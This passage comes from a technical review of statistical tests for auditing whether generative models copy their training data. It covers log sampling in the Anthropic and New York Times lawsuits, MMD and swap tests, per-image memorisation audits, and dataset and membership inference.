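In the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), the publishers defended a 5% margin of error as common, including for rare events. At the hearing, the experts for both sides accepted margins of 10% to 25%. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the judge chose a sample of 5 million, weighing precision against the burden on Anthropic.

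This calculation is for how often lyrics come up, not how often Claude copies them. If one in a hundred of those exchanges contained copied lyrics, the sample would include about three copies, and the margin of error on the copy rate would be larger than the rate itself.

Half of the records had to come from the 27 days before the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after. This gives both periods the same precision but over-represents the first. If people used Claude equally often throughout, the first period would supply 15% of all records, but it makes up 50% of the sample. Estimating an overall rate therefore requires reweighting the two halves.

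The publishers had also prompted Claude, and had handed over the nearly 5,000 prompts and outputs they relied on. Anthropic wanted the rest, arguing that each success might have taken hundreds of failures. The judge refused in May 2025, calling the request too broad at that stage. In December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025), she ordered the publishers to hand over all prompts and outputs from the investigation they ran after the lawsuit began, including the failures, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

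Magistrate Judge van Keulen had already told the publishers to count their own prompts within a set of 15,000 records, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025). Logs can contain a litigant's own test prompts, which are not ordinary use. Anthropic has since asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. EFF, a digital rights group, backed that request at the end of August 2026 in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

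### ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The first dispute in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* was about deleted chats. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise delete. She had raised the possibility that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall delete those chats, in which case the surviving logs would understate copying.

The *Proposed Order Re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025), which OpenAI drafted for the Southern District of New York, describes a two-sample check of this idea. The check would compare 5 million records from all chats with 5 million from chats that were neither deleted nor temporary, counting how often the prompts in each sample mentioned the publishers or a paywall.

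The design has a weakness: most of the chats in the first group also belong to the second. Suppose 10% of chats are deleted or temporary, and these contain the search terms twice as often as the rest. If the other chats have six hits per 100,000, the two samples would have about 330 and 300 hits, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. Comparing 5 million deleted or temporary chats with 5 million others would give about 600 hits against 300, a gap far larger than chance would explain.

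The parties also disagreed over the size of the main sample. According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million. In October 2025 they demanded all 20 million, while OpenAI wanted to hand over only those that matched search terms. OpenAI cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or between 200 and 1,200 in the sample. But search terms find a copied article only if the conversation contains one of them, and nobody could have estimated how many copies they missed.

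In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The 24 reproductions therefore provide no evidence about those chats or about newer models.

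In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A filter changes what users receive but not what the model has memorised, so logs from before and after it need separate estimates.

In July, the publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI misdescribed logs it could already search and so forced them to accept the smaller sample. Both sides have also asked for summary judgment. On November 2, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had not yet ruled.

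### A specification for one catalogue

For example, a publisher has 6,000 short English poems by 400 poets and wants to know whether a chatbot's poems on the same subjects have the same distribution as the publisher's. The auditor writes the following plan before collecting any outputs.

| Part of the audit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reference | Choose 200 poets at random, then one poem at random from each. |
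| Prompts | Choose one poem by each of the other 200 poets. Describe its subject, form, length and decade in a sentence, without quoting it, and ask for a poem that fits. |
| Settings | Send each prompt once, in a new session, with default settings and no web search. Record the model version and the date. |
| Matching | Leave out translations. Remove titles, names and the chatbot's remarks. Cut every poem after 20 lines. |
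| Failures | Don't retry refusals. Report how many there were and which subjects they concerned. |
| Controls | Compare the reference with the 200 poems behind the prompts, and with 200 poems from another publisher on similar subjects. |
| Test | Run MMDAgg once on embeddings from an encoder named in advance, at the 0.01 level. Also report the squared MMD at the median bandwidth. |

The poets are in two groups so that no prompt describes a reference poem. If the prompts did, every output would have a partner in the reference sample, and the test would reject too rarely, as it did with the paired pictures. Taking one poem per poet keeps the works independent. The choice of MMDAgg follows Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, who recommend fixing the test in advance and reporting the preprocessing and sample size with the result.

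If the patent rule of thumb also holds for poems, 200 poems in each sample would usually be enough to detect a squared MMD of 0.025. The first control checks the software and the cleaning rules. The second compares the reference with the other publisher's poems. If they are as far from the reference as the chatbot's poems are, the chatbot's gap is no larger than the usual one between two poetry lists. To look for copies, the auditor has to search all 6,000 poems for a match to each output, and she reports that search separately.

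If the main test rejects, she can write: "Given one-sentence descriptions of poems from the catalogue, this version of the chatbot, at its default settings and without web search, wrote poems whose distribution differs from the catalogue's, as measured by this encoder. The test has at most a 1% chance of reporting a difference when there is none."

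## Tests that compare training data with held-out data

An original Dutch still life generated by a model will be close to some still life in its training data, because any new picture of lemons and pewter would be. An auditor who measures only the distance from outputs to training works can't distinguish this similarity from copying. She also needs held-out works, to measure how close new works from the same source usually come to the training works. A test for copying therefore compares samples of outputs, training works and held-out works.

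In a plain two-sample test, decoder traces, image size or the headings a chatbot tends to add set outputs apart from all human works, whether or not the model trained on those works. Held-out works also help with this problem, because these features change the outputs' distances to the training and held-out works by about the same amount and so largely cancel out when the two distances are compared.

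### The relative MMD test

Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, developed a kernel test for three samples. They wanted to find out which of two generative models produces samples closer to real data. In a memorisation check, the outputs G take the place of the real data, and the training works T and held-out works H take the place of the two models. The null hypothesis is that the outputs are at least as close to the held-out works as to the training works:

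MMD(G, H) ≤ MMD(G, T).

The test statistic is the difference between the two estimates, D = MMD²(G, H) − MMD²(G, T), and the p-value is Φ(−D/s), where s is the standard error of D. Both estimates use the same outputs, so part of their random error cancels. Bounliphone and colleagues account for this when calculating s, and their test had more power than one that split the outputs in two to keep the estimates independent. The p-value formula needs large samples, and it assumes that the outputs differ in distribution from both other samples, as most generators' outputs do.

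Esteban, Hyland and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, used this test to check whether a generator trained on the vital signs of 17,693 intensive-care patients had memorised and leaked their records. The average p-value was 0.40 for the patient data and between 0.07 and 0.59 for four other datasets. They concluded that the generated series looked no more like the training set than like the test set.

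That conclusion depends on whether the test can detect copying. Meehan and colleagues examined this with a simple generator that picks a training point at random and adds a little noise. With less noise, the outputs are closer to exact copies. They used 2,000 training points in two dimensions, 1,000 held-out points and 1,000 outputs. The p-value stayed above 0.5 at every noise level, so the test did not distinguish near-exact copying from the best-fitting amount of noise.

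A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the corpus has M works, all of them in T, and a share ε of the outputs are copies. With κ again the average similarity between different works, the reasoning used earlier for the two-sample test shows that copying raises D by only

2ε(1 − κ)/M.

With 1,000 works, 10% copies and κ = 0.6, this is 0.00008. Two random groups of 1,000 real works will also differ by chance in how close they are to the outputs. If the witness function typically varies by 0.05 from one real work to the next, chance moves D by about 2 × 0.05 × √(2/1,000), or 0.0045, which is more than fifty times the effect of the copies. Collecting more outputs doesn't help, because neither figure depends on their number. Nor does it matter whether the copies come from ten works or from all 1,000. A larger corpus makes the problem worse, because the effect shrinks like 1/M and the noise only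 like 1/√M.

Which sample is closer can depend on the kernel, as with the two music generators. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Anchor-based Maximum Discrepancy for Relative Similarity Testing*, warn that someone who fixes the hypothesis first can then look for a kernel that supports it. Their test searches for the kernel that makes the difference between the two distances largest in either direction, uses it to determine which distribution is closer, and then checks whether the difference is significant. This makes it harder for a litigant to pick a convenient kernel. But Zhou and colleagues designed the test to compare whole distributions, so a few copies could still change the averages too little to be detected.

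### The data-copying test

Meehan and colleagues avoid this averaging by looking only at the nearest training work:

1. For each output and each held-out work, find the distance to its nearest training work.
2. Compare every output with every held-out work, and count the pairs U in which the output is the further one from the training works.
3. With n outputs and m held-out works, compute Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

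If the outputs have the same distribution as the source, the output should be further away in about half of the pairs, and Z should be near zero. With 100 outputs and 100 held-out works, there are 10,000 pairs. If the output is further away in only 3,500 of them, Z is −3.7. Meehan and colleagues interpret a strongly negative Z as copying and a strongly positive Z as a poor fit.

A model can copy in one region and fit badly in another, and the two effects can cancel out in the overall score. Meehan and colleagues therefore also divide the space into cells, compute Z in each, and average the results. For one model of handwritten digits, one cell scored −8.5 and another +3.3. The method requires many held-out works. For BigGAN, an image generator from 2018, Meehan and colleagues had only 50 held-out pictures per class, enough for three cells.

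Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, applied the test to generators of three-dimensional shapes. On chairs, one older model scored −7.0 and produced near-copies of training chairs, while a newer one scored +9.3 and produced clearly new chairs. They compared scores only between models of similar quality, because badly formed shapes lie far from every training shape and raise the score. They also trained an image generator for comparison, and an auditor could report the same images as severe copying or as the opposite, depending on the encoder. The score was −8.7 with SSCD, the copy-detection encoder described earlier, and +8.6 with DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder.

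### A false alarm from a model that saw nothing

The score has a more basic flaw, which Majhi and Bagchi demonstrate with artificial data. They drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. Three models without access to the training points each produced 500 points from a bell curve that was narrower than the real one, equally wide, or wider. A fourth model copied a fifth of its points from the training set, with slight noise. The last column gives the p-value of the swap test, Majhi and Bagchi's own method.

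| Model | Mean distance to nearest training point (held-out: 2.14) | Data-copying score | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | p = 0.91 |
| Equally wide, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | p = 0.74 |
| Wider, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | p = 0.79 |
| Equally wide, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | p = 0.0005 |

The narrower model's score is far more extreme than the real copier's because its points cluster in the middle of the distribution, close to every real point, whether training or held-out. The data-copying test doesn't measure the generated points' distance to the held-out points, so it can't detect that they are close to both sets.

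In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) found signs of the same problem in real image generators. They recomputed the cell-averaged score with test images in place of the training images. The models could not have memorised the test images, yet the scores hardly changed. Stein and colleagues suspect the score mainly reflects a lack of variety in the outputs. They recommend searching for copied images directly, although this takes a lot of work and tuning.

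The test can also miss blatant copying. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a model that outputs a training point 40% of the time and a badly fitting point otherwise. The test misses the copying because the bad points lie far enough from the training data to cancel the copies' effect on the result.

To prevent this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues define copying for one training work at a time. They draw a small ball around the work and compare how often outputs and new human works land in it. An output in the ball is a copy if outputs land there at least λ times as often as new works do and at most a share γ of new works land there. Suppose an auditor sets λ to 10 and γ to 0.1%. If one in 10,000 new works lands in the ball but one in 100 outputs does, those outputs are copies. For the 40% copier, this definition gives a copy rate of 40%.

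The rate is hard to estimate because hardly any real works fall in such a small ball. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count the works in a larger ball and scale the count down, which is only reliable if the distribution is smooth. They acknowledge that a model could copy its training pictures with a colour filter added and not meet the definition, because the results would be far from the originals in pixel space.

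### The swap test

Majhi and Bagchi keep the three samples but change what the auditor shuffles. In the permutation test described earlier, she shuffles outputs together with reference works. In the swap test, she leaves the outputs alone and shuffles which real works count as training works:

1. Take m training works and m held-out works.
2. Compute a statistic that is high when the outputs resemble the training works more than the held-out works. One example is the share of outputs whose nearest real work is a training work.
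3. Pool the 2m real works and divide them at random into two groups of m. Call one group "training" and the other "held-out", and recompute the statistic with the same outputs.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and compute the p-value as in the ordinary permutation test.

The test is exact if the developer chose the training works at random. For example, if the developer randomly picks three of six photographs for training, there are 20 possible picks. If the model would produce the same outputs whichever three it trained on, all 20 picks remain equally likely given the outputs, so the actual pick has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score. If the outputs depend on which photographs the model trained on, the picks are no longer equally likely.

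In the artificial example, the narrower model's points are as close to the held-out points as to the training points. Shuffling doesn't change that, so the p-value is unremarkable.

The swap test also remains valid in some cases that would invalidate an ordinary permutation test. The auditor never shuffles the model's outputs, so they don't have to be independent, and she can collect fifty from one prompt. She can use any encoder or distance, and can set a threshold or fit a projection on the pooled real works, as long as she ignores the labels that mark which were used for training. If the developer randomly assigned artists instead of individual works, she has to shuffle the labels by artist. Near-duplicates on both sides of the split don't cause false alarms, but they lower the test's power, since a copy of one is also close to the other.

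An auditor without a random split has to argue that her held-out works match the training works in every respect that affects the statistic.

### Twenty-nine generators with known copy rates

The swap test is valid for any statistic, but the meaning of a rejection depends on which statistic the auditor chooses. Majhi and Bagchi compared several statistics on 29 image generators, which they had trained on between 50 and 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They drew 500 outputs from each generator and counted an output as a copy if its distance in pixel space from a training picture was less than a quarter of the typical distance between a real picture and its nearest neighbour.

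The diffusion model trained on 100 pictures produced 483 copies in 500 outputs, and the one trained on 500 pictures produced 103. Two models trained on 1,000 pictures produced 2 and 6 copies. Another, trained on 1,000 pictures for three times as long, produced 24, and Majhi and Bagchi excluded this borderline case. Four of the remaining generators produced copies in at least a fifth of their outputs. The other 24 generators produced at most six copies each.

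Every statistic detected the four models that copied their training data. The table shows how many of the 24 other models each statistic flagged at the 0.05 level. The held-out pictures came either from a random split or from CIFAR-10's standard test set.

| Statistic | How the p-value was calculated | Flagged, random split | Flagged, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-copying score | normal curve | 10 | 12 |
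| Nearest-neighbour fraction | swap test | 7 | 7 |
| Data-copying score | swap test | 5 | 5 |
| Data-copying score, averaged over cells | swap test | 4 | 6 |
| Near-duplicate overlap | swap test | 1 | 0 |
| Near-duplicate count | swap test | 0 | 0 |

(Three generators trained on all 50,000 pictures had no unused ones left, so they kept the test set in both columns.)

The nearest-neighbour fraction is the example from step 2. The near-duplicate count is the number of outputs within the cut-off of a training picture, minus the number within the cut-off of a held-out picture. For the overlap, Majhi and Bagchi place a small ball around every output and every training picture, then count the separate regions where output balls overlap training balls. If the training pictures are far enough apart, this count is the number of different pictures copied, however often the model copies each. They add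 up the counts over all ball sizes up to the cut-off and subtract the same total for held-out pictures.

The normal curve fits the data-copying score badly, as the first row shows. If the curve were right, the score would have averaged about zero when Majhi and Bagchi shuffled the labels. Instead, the average ranged from −10.8 for some diffusion models to +14.8 for another type of generator.

The near-duplicate count did best, but it had an advantage because Majhi and Bagchi defined the true copies by almost the same rule, applied to full pictures instead of the five-number summaries that the statistics used. There were also only 24 generators, many of them built alike, so even with zero false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 12%.

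### Overfitting without reproduction

The swap test's null hypothesis is that the outputs don't depend on which works the model trained on. This is false for an overfitted model, so the seven rejections using the nearest-neighbour fraction were correct.

Suppose a random split puts more red cars among the training pictures than among the held-out ones. A model that learns this difference will produce too many red cars, and its outputs will be closer to the training pictures on average, even if every car is new. Such differences are large when the training set is small. One generator trained on 50 pictures produced 500 outputs, none of which was a copy, but 83.6% of them were closer to a training picture than to a held-out one, and the nearest-neighbour fraction gave a p-value of 0.011.

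Such a result is evidence that the model learned from these particular works, which may help a rights holder whose opponent denies using them. To show reproduction, an auditor needs a statistic that responds only when outputs are very close to training works in the embedding space.

Such a statistic is also better at finding rare copies. Majhi and Bagchi took a model that copied nothing and replaced some of its 500 outputs with slightly noisy copies of different training pictures. They then tested the outputs against 1,000 training and 1,000 unseen pictures, five times per setting. With ten copies, or 2% of the outputs, tests using the near-duplicate count and the overlap rejected the null hypothesis in every run. With five copies, these tests rejected it in at least three of the five runs. Tests using the nearest-neighbour fraction and the data-copying score needed fifty copies to reject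 it in at least four of five runs.

These figures count only copies of works that the auditor has on file. If she tests a fifth of the corpus and the model copies evenly from all of it, the model has to make about five times as many copies in total to reach these figures.

### Where to set the cut-off

A near-duplicate count depends on its cut-off. Majhi and Bagchi varied theirs from 0.15 to 0.5 of the typical spacing for six borderline generators, which changed the count's decision for three of them. At 0.15 the count missed the model that copied a fifth of the time, and at 0.5 it flagged two models that copied almost nothing. The overlap's decision changed for two generators, but it never missed the model that copied a fifth of the time. An auditor should fix the cut-off before seeing the outputs.

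Recent research on diffusion models often uses a fixed rule without held-out works. Both *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) and *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) count an output as memorised if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The rule adapts to how crowded the data are, but it can miss a copy of an image that appears twice in the corpus, because the two nearest images are equally far away. *Early Signatures* adds a standard error for the share of outputs it counts as memorised. This reflects the random choice of outputs and doesn't show how often the rule would flag new work. An auditor could find out by also applying the rule to held-out works and shuffling the labels.

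The choice of space also limits what the auditor can find. In pixel space, a copy with the same layout but different details can be far from its original. SSCD recognises such copies, but its distances are so similar that a count based on small balls does not work. For Stable Diffusion images generated from prompts known to trigger copying, the overlap gave p = 0.89 in SSCD's space, while a direct comparison of SSCD similarities gave p = 0.0005. Majhi and Bagchi therefore count near-duplicates in pixel space and use SSCD similarity to audit single images.

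### Auditing one image at a time

A rights holder usually wants to know whether a model copied particular works. Majhi and Bagchi tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using MemBench, a collection of prompts that make the model reproduce training images. They could still retrieve 61 of the original images, which together had 1,826 prompts.

They compared each image with control images, as outlined earlier. The controls were training images that the model had not memorised, and the audit had three steps:

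1. Generate pictures from the prompts that belong to the suspect image, and take the median of their SSCD similarities to it.
2. Do the same for 300 control images, using each one's own caption as the prompt.
3. The suspect image's p-value is (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high)/301.

To correct for testing 61 images at once, Majhi and Bagchi use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries in the final list. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/61. She certifies the images ranked 1 through k.

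This gave a list of 36 images. At rank 36 the limit is 0.0295, so at most seven of the 300 controls could score as high as a listed image or higher. The listed images had a median similarity of 0.455 to their own outputs, against 0.057 for the controls. On average, no more than 5% of the entries on such a list should be wrong, but this doesn't give the probability that any one image is on it by mistake.

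The number of controls matters more than the number of generated pictures. With 61 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/62, and the audit certified 32 images. With 300 controls, the audit certified about as many images using two generated pictures per suspect image as it did using the full set of pictures.

### Two wrong ways to calibrate

A suspect image and the outputs from its caption should be compared with other images and the outputs from their own captions, so that the caption affects both sides in the same way. If a caption describes a red barn in snow, the output will look more like the photograph of that barn than like a random picture, even if the model has never stored the photograph. A test that only checks whether the outputs resemble the suspect image more than random images will therefore produce false positives. Majhi and Bagchi tried this simpler test on 2,365 control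 images, none of them memorised, and got 596 false discoveries.

A second mistake is to build the controls from a mixed pool. Majhi and Bagchi took one output for each of many control captions, drew 21 similarities at random from this pool, and used their median as a control score. Over many repetitions, these medians had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 when all the outputs for a control came from a single caption, as they do for a suspect image. Some captions lead to higher similarities than others, and mixing captions averages out this difference. With the pool as its reference, the audit listed 47 images instead of 36.

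Majhi and Bagchi also checked the correct version for false alarms. They set aside 61 controls, treated them as suspects and compared them with the other 239. The audit certified any of them in only 0.01% of 20,000 random repetitions.

### Typical copies, occasional copies and templates

The median similarity only detects images that the model reproduces most of the time, so it would miss an image copied in one output out of ten. To find such images, Majhi and Bagchi used the highest similarity instead, for both suspects and controls, and certified about 46 of the 61 images.

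The difference matters when a developer claims to have fixed a model. MemBench's own rule uses no control images and flags an image if any output's similarity to it is above 0.5. Adding random words to the prompts reduced the number of images flagged by this rule from 39 to 22, and the number flagged by the median-based audit from 36 to 11. One method of changing the prompt's internal representation reduced the audit's count to zero, but the rule still flagged 21 images. The developer could then say that the audit no longer detected copying in typical outputs, but not that copying had stopped.

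The audit also fails if it tests for the wrong original. Stable Diffusion 2 often reproduces a template shared by many training images, such as one room photographed with different floors. Majhi and Bagchi matched captions to find 164 candidate images for this model. The audit certified none of them, although 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs were close to at least one candidate. When they grouped the candidates into 56 families of similar images and tested each family, 27 passed. They consider this count approximate because the controls were ordinary captions and most of the candidates showed flooring.

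## When the auditor cannot see the training corpus

Most auditors will never see a commercial model's training corpus, and Mukherjee and Chang present the MMD test as a way around this. The auditor can compute the test with only a batch of outputs and a proxy reference, but the result is relevant to regurgitation only if the proxy resembles the corpus.

In the art study, for example, the Impressionist paintings in AI-ArtBench stand in for the Impressionist pictures in the models' training data. Training data from the web probably also includes pictures of Impressionist art on mugs and book covers and in museum snapshots, which a curated collection leaves out.

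### How far a proxy can mislead

Let Q be the distribution of the outputs, R that of the proxy and P that of the corpus. The MMD obeys the triangle inequality, so

|MMD(Q, R) − MMD(R, P)| ≤ MMD(Q, P) ≤ MMD(Q, R) + MMD(R, P).

The auditor wants to know MMD(Q, P) but can only estimate MMD(Q, R). How much she learns about MMD(Q, P) from that estimate depends on MMD(R, P), the gap between the proxy and the corpus, which she can't measure.

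Mukherjee and Chang found an average squared MMD of 0.837 between Stable Diffusion's pictures and human art, which corresponds to an MMD of 0.915. If the human art, used as a proxy for the training corpus, is as close to the corpus as Impressionism is to Realism (squared MMD 0.027, MMD 0.164), then the MMD between the outputs and the corpus is between 0.75 and 1.08, so they can't have the same distribution. If the proxy is instead as far from the corpus as Art Nouveau is from ukiyo-e (squared MMD 0.859), the lower bound drops to 0.01, and the outputs could match the corpus almost perfectly.

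This is only an illustration, because Mukherjee and Chang's values can't be combined this way. The inequality holds for one fixed kernel, and they reset the bandwidth for each comparison. An auditor who wants to use the bound should set the bandwidth once, on all the works she has, pooled together.

A model that only outputs random works from its corpus has Q = P, so its distance from the proxy equals the corpus's distance from the proxy. With enough works, the test will reject, but only because the proxy's compilers chose different works from those in the corpus. To rule out such a model, the auditor needs independent reason to believe that the distance between proxy and corpus is smaller than the distance she measured.

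Comparing two proxies can show that at least one represents the corpus poorly. If they are 0.4 apart, then by the triangle inequality at least one must be 0.2 or more from the corpus. But two proxies that are close to each other could both be far from the corpus, as two museum collections may be from a web crawl.

### Dataset inference

An auditor without the corpus can also check whether the model predicts the suspect works unusually well. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its loss on a text is low when it predicts the text well. Training lowers the loss on the training works, so the auditor can use the loss, or a related score, to guess whether the developer trained on a particular text. This is called a membership inference attack. Whether the developer trained on a work is a fourth question, separate from the three about copying, because a model can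 learn from a work without ever reproducing it.

The effect on a single text is usually too weak to detect, so dataset inference combines evidence from many texts. *Dataset Inference* (2021), by Maini and co-authors, introduced the method for image classifiers, which tend to place training pictures further from the boundaries between classes than new pictures. The owner of a private dataset could use as few as 50 of its pictures to show, with over 99% confidence, that someone had stolen the data or the model. A reply, *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022), calculated that even in a simple linear model, false accusations are likely when the owner tests only a few pictures.

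Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the method to language models:

1. The author supplies published works that the developer may have used, and private works from the same distribution, such as unpublished drafts.
2. A neutral arbiter, who can see the model's loss, computes 52 membership scores for each text.
3. On half of the texts, the arbiter fits a linear regression that weights the scores to separate published works from private ones.
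4. On the other half, the arbiter applies those weights and uses a t-test to check whether the published works look more like training data.

They tried this on the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public and comes with matching validation texts that the models never trained on. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 validation texts, the p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile, and often around 10⁻³⁰. When they compared validation texts with other validation texts, the p-value was never below 0.1. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 20 comparisons don't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 14%.

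Commercial services may not reveal the loss, so later methods try to work without it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only the model's answers, but it excludes cases where the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect samples. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on some of the suspect works and measures how its outputs change on the rest. The outputs change more if the model had already trained on these works.

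Step 1 also requires the private works to come from the same distribution as the published ones, and this is harder to satisfy. The Pile's validation texts meet this requirement, but few authors have a comparable set of unpublished work.

### Classifiers that never query the model

Researchers without a random split have often used works published after the model's training ended as the held-out data. Maini and colleagues show the problem with this. They tested a well-known attack on Wikipedia articles from before and after the cut-off and measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random held-out one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attack got about 0.7. They then replaced the older articles with ones from the Pile's validation set, which the model had not trained on either. The AUC was still 0.7, so the attack was detecting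 the age of the articles instead of their use in training.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found the same fault in eight published test collections. They built "blind" classifiers that use only the texts or captions and never query a model. The table shows the share of training items each method found at a fixed false alarm rate.

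| Test collection | False alarm rate | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For WikiMIA, a rule that only checked whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 or later found 52.3% of the training items, more than the best attack. LAION-MI's two groups were deliberately matched, but the held-out captions had been machine-translated into English, and certain characters were still much more common in the training captions. The papers in the last row come from February and March 2023, just before and after the cut-off, yet the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template.

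These results show that we can't use the test collections to determine whether the attacks extract anything from the model, because the texts alone are enough to identify which ones were in the training data.

As a preliminary check, the auditor can run an MMD test comparing the suspect works with the held-out works, without involving the model. If the test rejects, the two sets already differ, and a difference in the model's loss between them may have nothing to do with training. If the test does not reject, the loss comparison may still be unreliable.

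### One blogger's posts

In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger and split them into three groups. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on one group and ran dataset inference on the other two, treating one as the suspect works and the other as held-out data. The model had been trained on neither of these two, yet the p-value was 0.002 with five passages from each post and below 0.001 with ten or more. The two groups differed only slightly, and a classifier trained to tell them apart had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59.

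They attribute the false accusations to small differences in topic between posts, but a valid test allows for the differences that any random split leaves. The more basic fault is probably that the t-test treated passages from the same post as independent. An auditor could avoid this by shuffling the labels by post and repeating the entire procedure, including the regression, for each shuffle.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that an author could cheat by supplying held-out works that differ from the published ones. The developer would then look guilty whatever it had trained on.

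### Synthetic held-out works

Their solution is to have a language model write the held-out data. Asking GPT-4 for paraphrases didn't work, since a classifier could tell them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. The paraphrases greatly overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". Instead, they cut the author's texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tuned a Llama model on some of them. They gave this model the beginnings of the other passages to complete, then compared its endings with the author's. For the blog posts, the AUC was only 0.52.

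Because the real and synthetic endings still differ, the auditor trains two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second classifier does better than the first, the auditor takes this as a sign that the developer trained on the works.

On 16 parts of the Pile, this method detected training use every time at the 0.05 level and produced no false positives. But four of the 16 p-values for unused texts were between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the 0.1 level that Maini and colleagues used. The paper's text reports all 16 as above 0.1.

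One reason to expect such errors is that the suspect model is usually much better at evaluating text than the small classifier, so its scores may help the classifier recognise synthetic endings even if the developer never used the author's works. Adding the scores improved the classifier's AUC by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points in all four cases.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried the method on smaller sets of texts, the size of a typical AI benchmark. The method gave the right answer in 12 of 32 cases and missed nearly every set that the developer had used. The text-only classifier already had an AUC above 0.78, so the membership scores could hardly improve it. This problem largely disappeared when the generator had trained on nearly all of a large subset, and the classifier's AUC on web text fell to 0.548. The method may therefore suit a publisher with a large archive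 better than an author with one book.

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate what share of a set of images a developer used. They create altered versions of the suspect images with an image generator of a different type from the suspect model, and treat these as held-out data. They also run the real images through the generator's autoencoder, so that both sets carry the same decoder traces. The membership scores of the suspect images should then follow a mixture,

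p_suspect = π p_used + (1 − π) p_unused,

where π is the share used. The synthetic images supply p_unused, and standard methods for mixtures estimate π. One such method, which they mention in their review, compares mean embeddings, the same quantities that define the MMD.

The estimates were off by an average of 0.058 for one of the five models tested, and by less than 0.1 for most of the others. The calculation took about 42 minutes on one processor for 1,000 suspect images. An earlier method would have needed more than 1,500 hours to train even one model for comparison.

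They left out the case where the developer had used none of the images, which they consider a job for dataset inference. A court would need to know how often the method estimates that an innocent developer used 5% or 10% of the images. They link this share to the "amount and substantiality" factor in American fair use law, but that factor concerns how much of a copyrighted work someone used, not how much of a catalogue.

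### Why proof needs randomisation

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even with better scores and better-matched texts, an outside auditor can't directly measure the false alarm rate, which is the probability that the test accuses a developer who did not train on the work. To do so, the auditor would have to retrain the model many times without the work, using a corpus that outsiders can't see. Testing the existing model on other works doesn't measure the same thing, because the model may predict the disputed work well for reasons unrelated to having trained on it.

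They also object to using unpublished drafts as held-out data. A final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model might predict it better even if it was trained on neither. A deeper problem is that publishing a work changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and a developer removes every Harry Potter book from its corpus and trains on the rest of the web. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction. Comparing the published book with a version about Leo Osborne would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the book.

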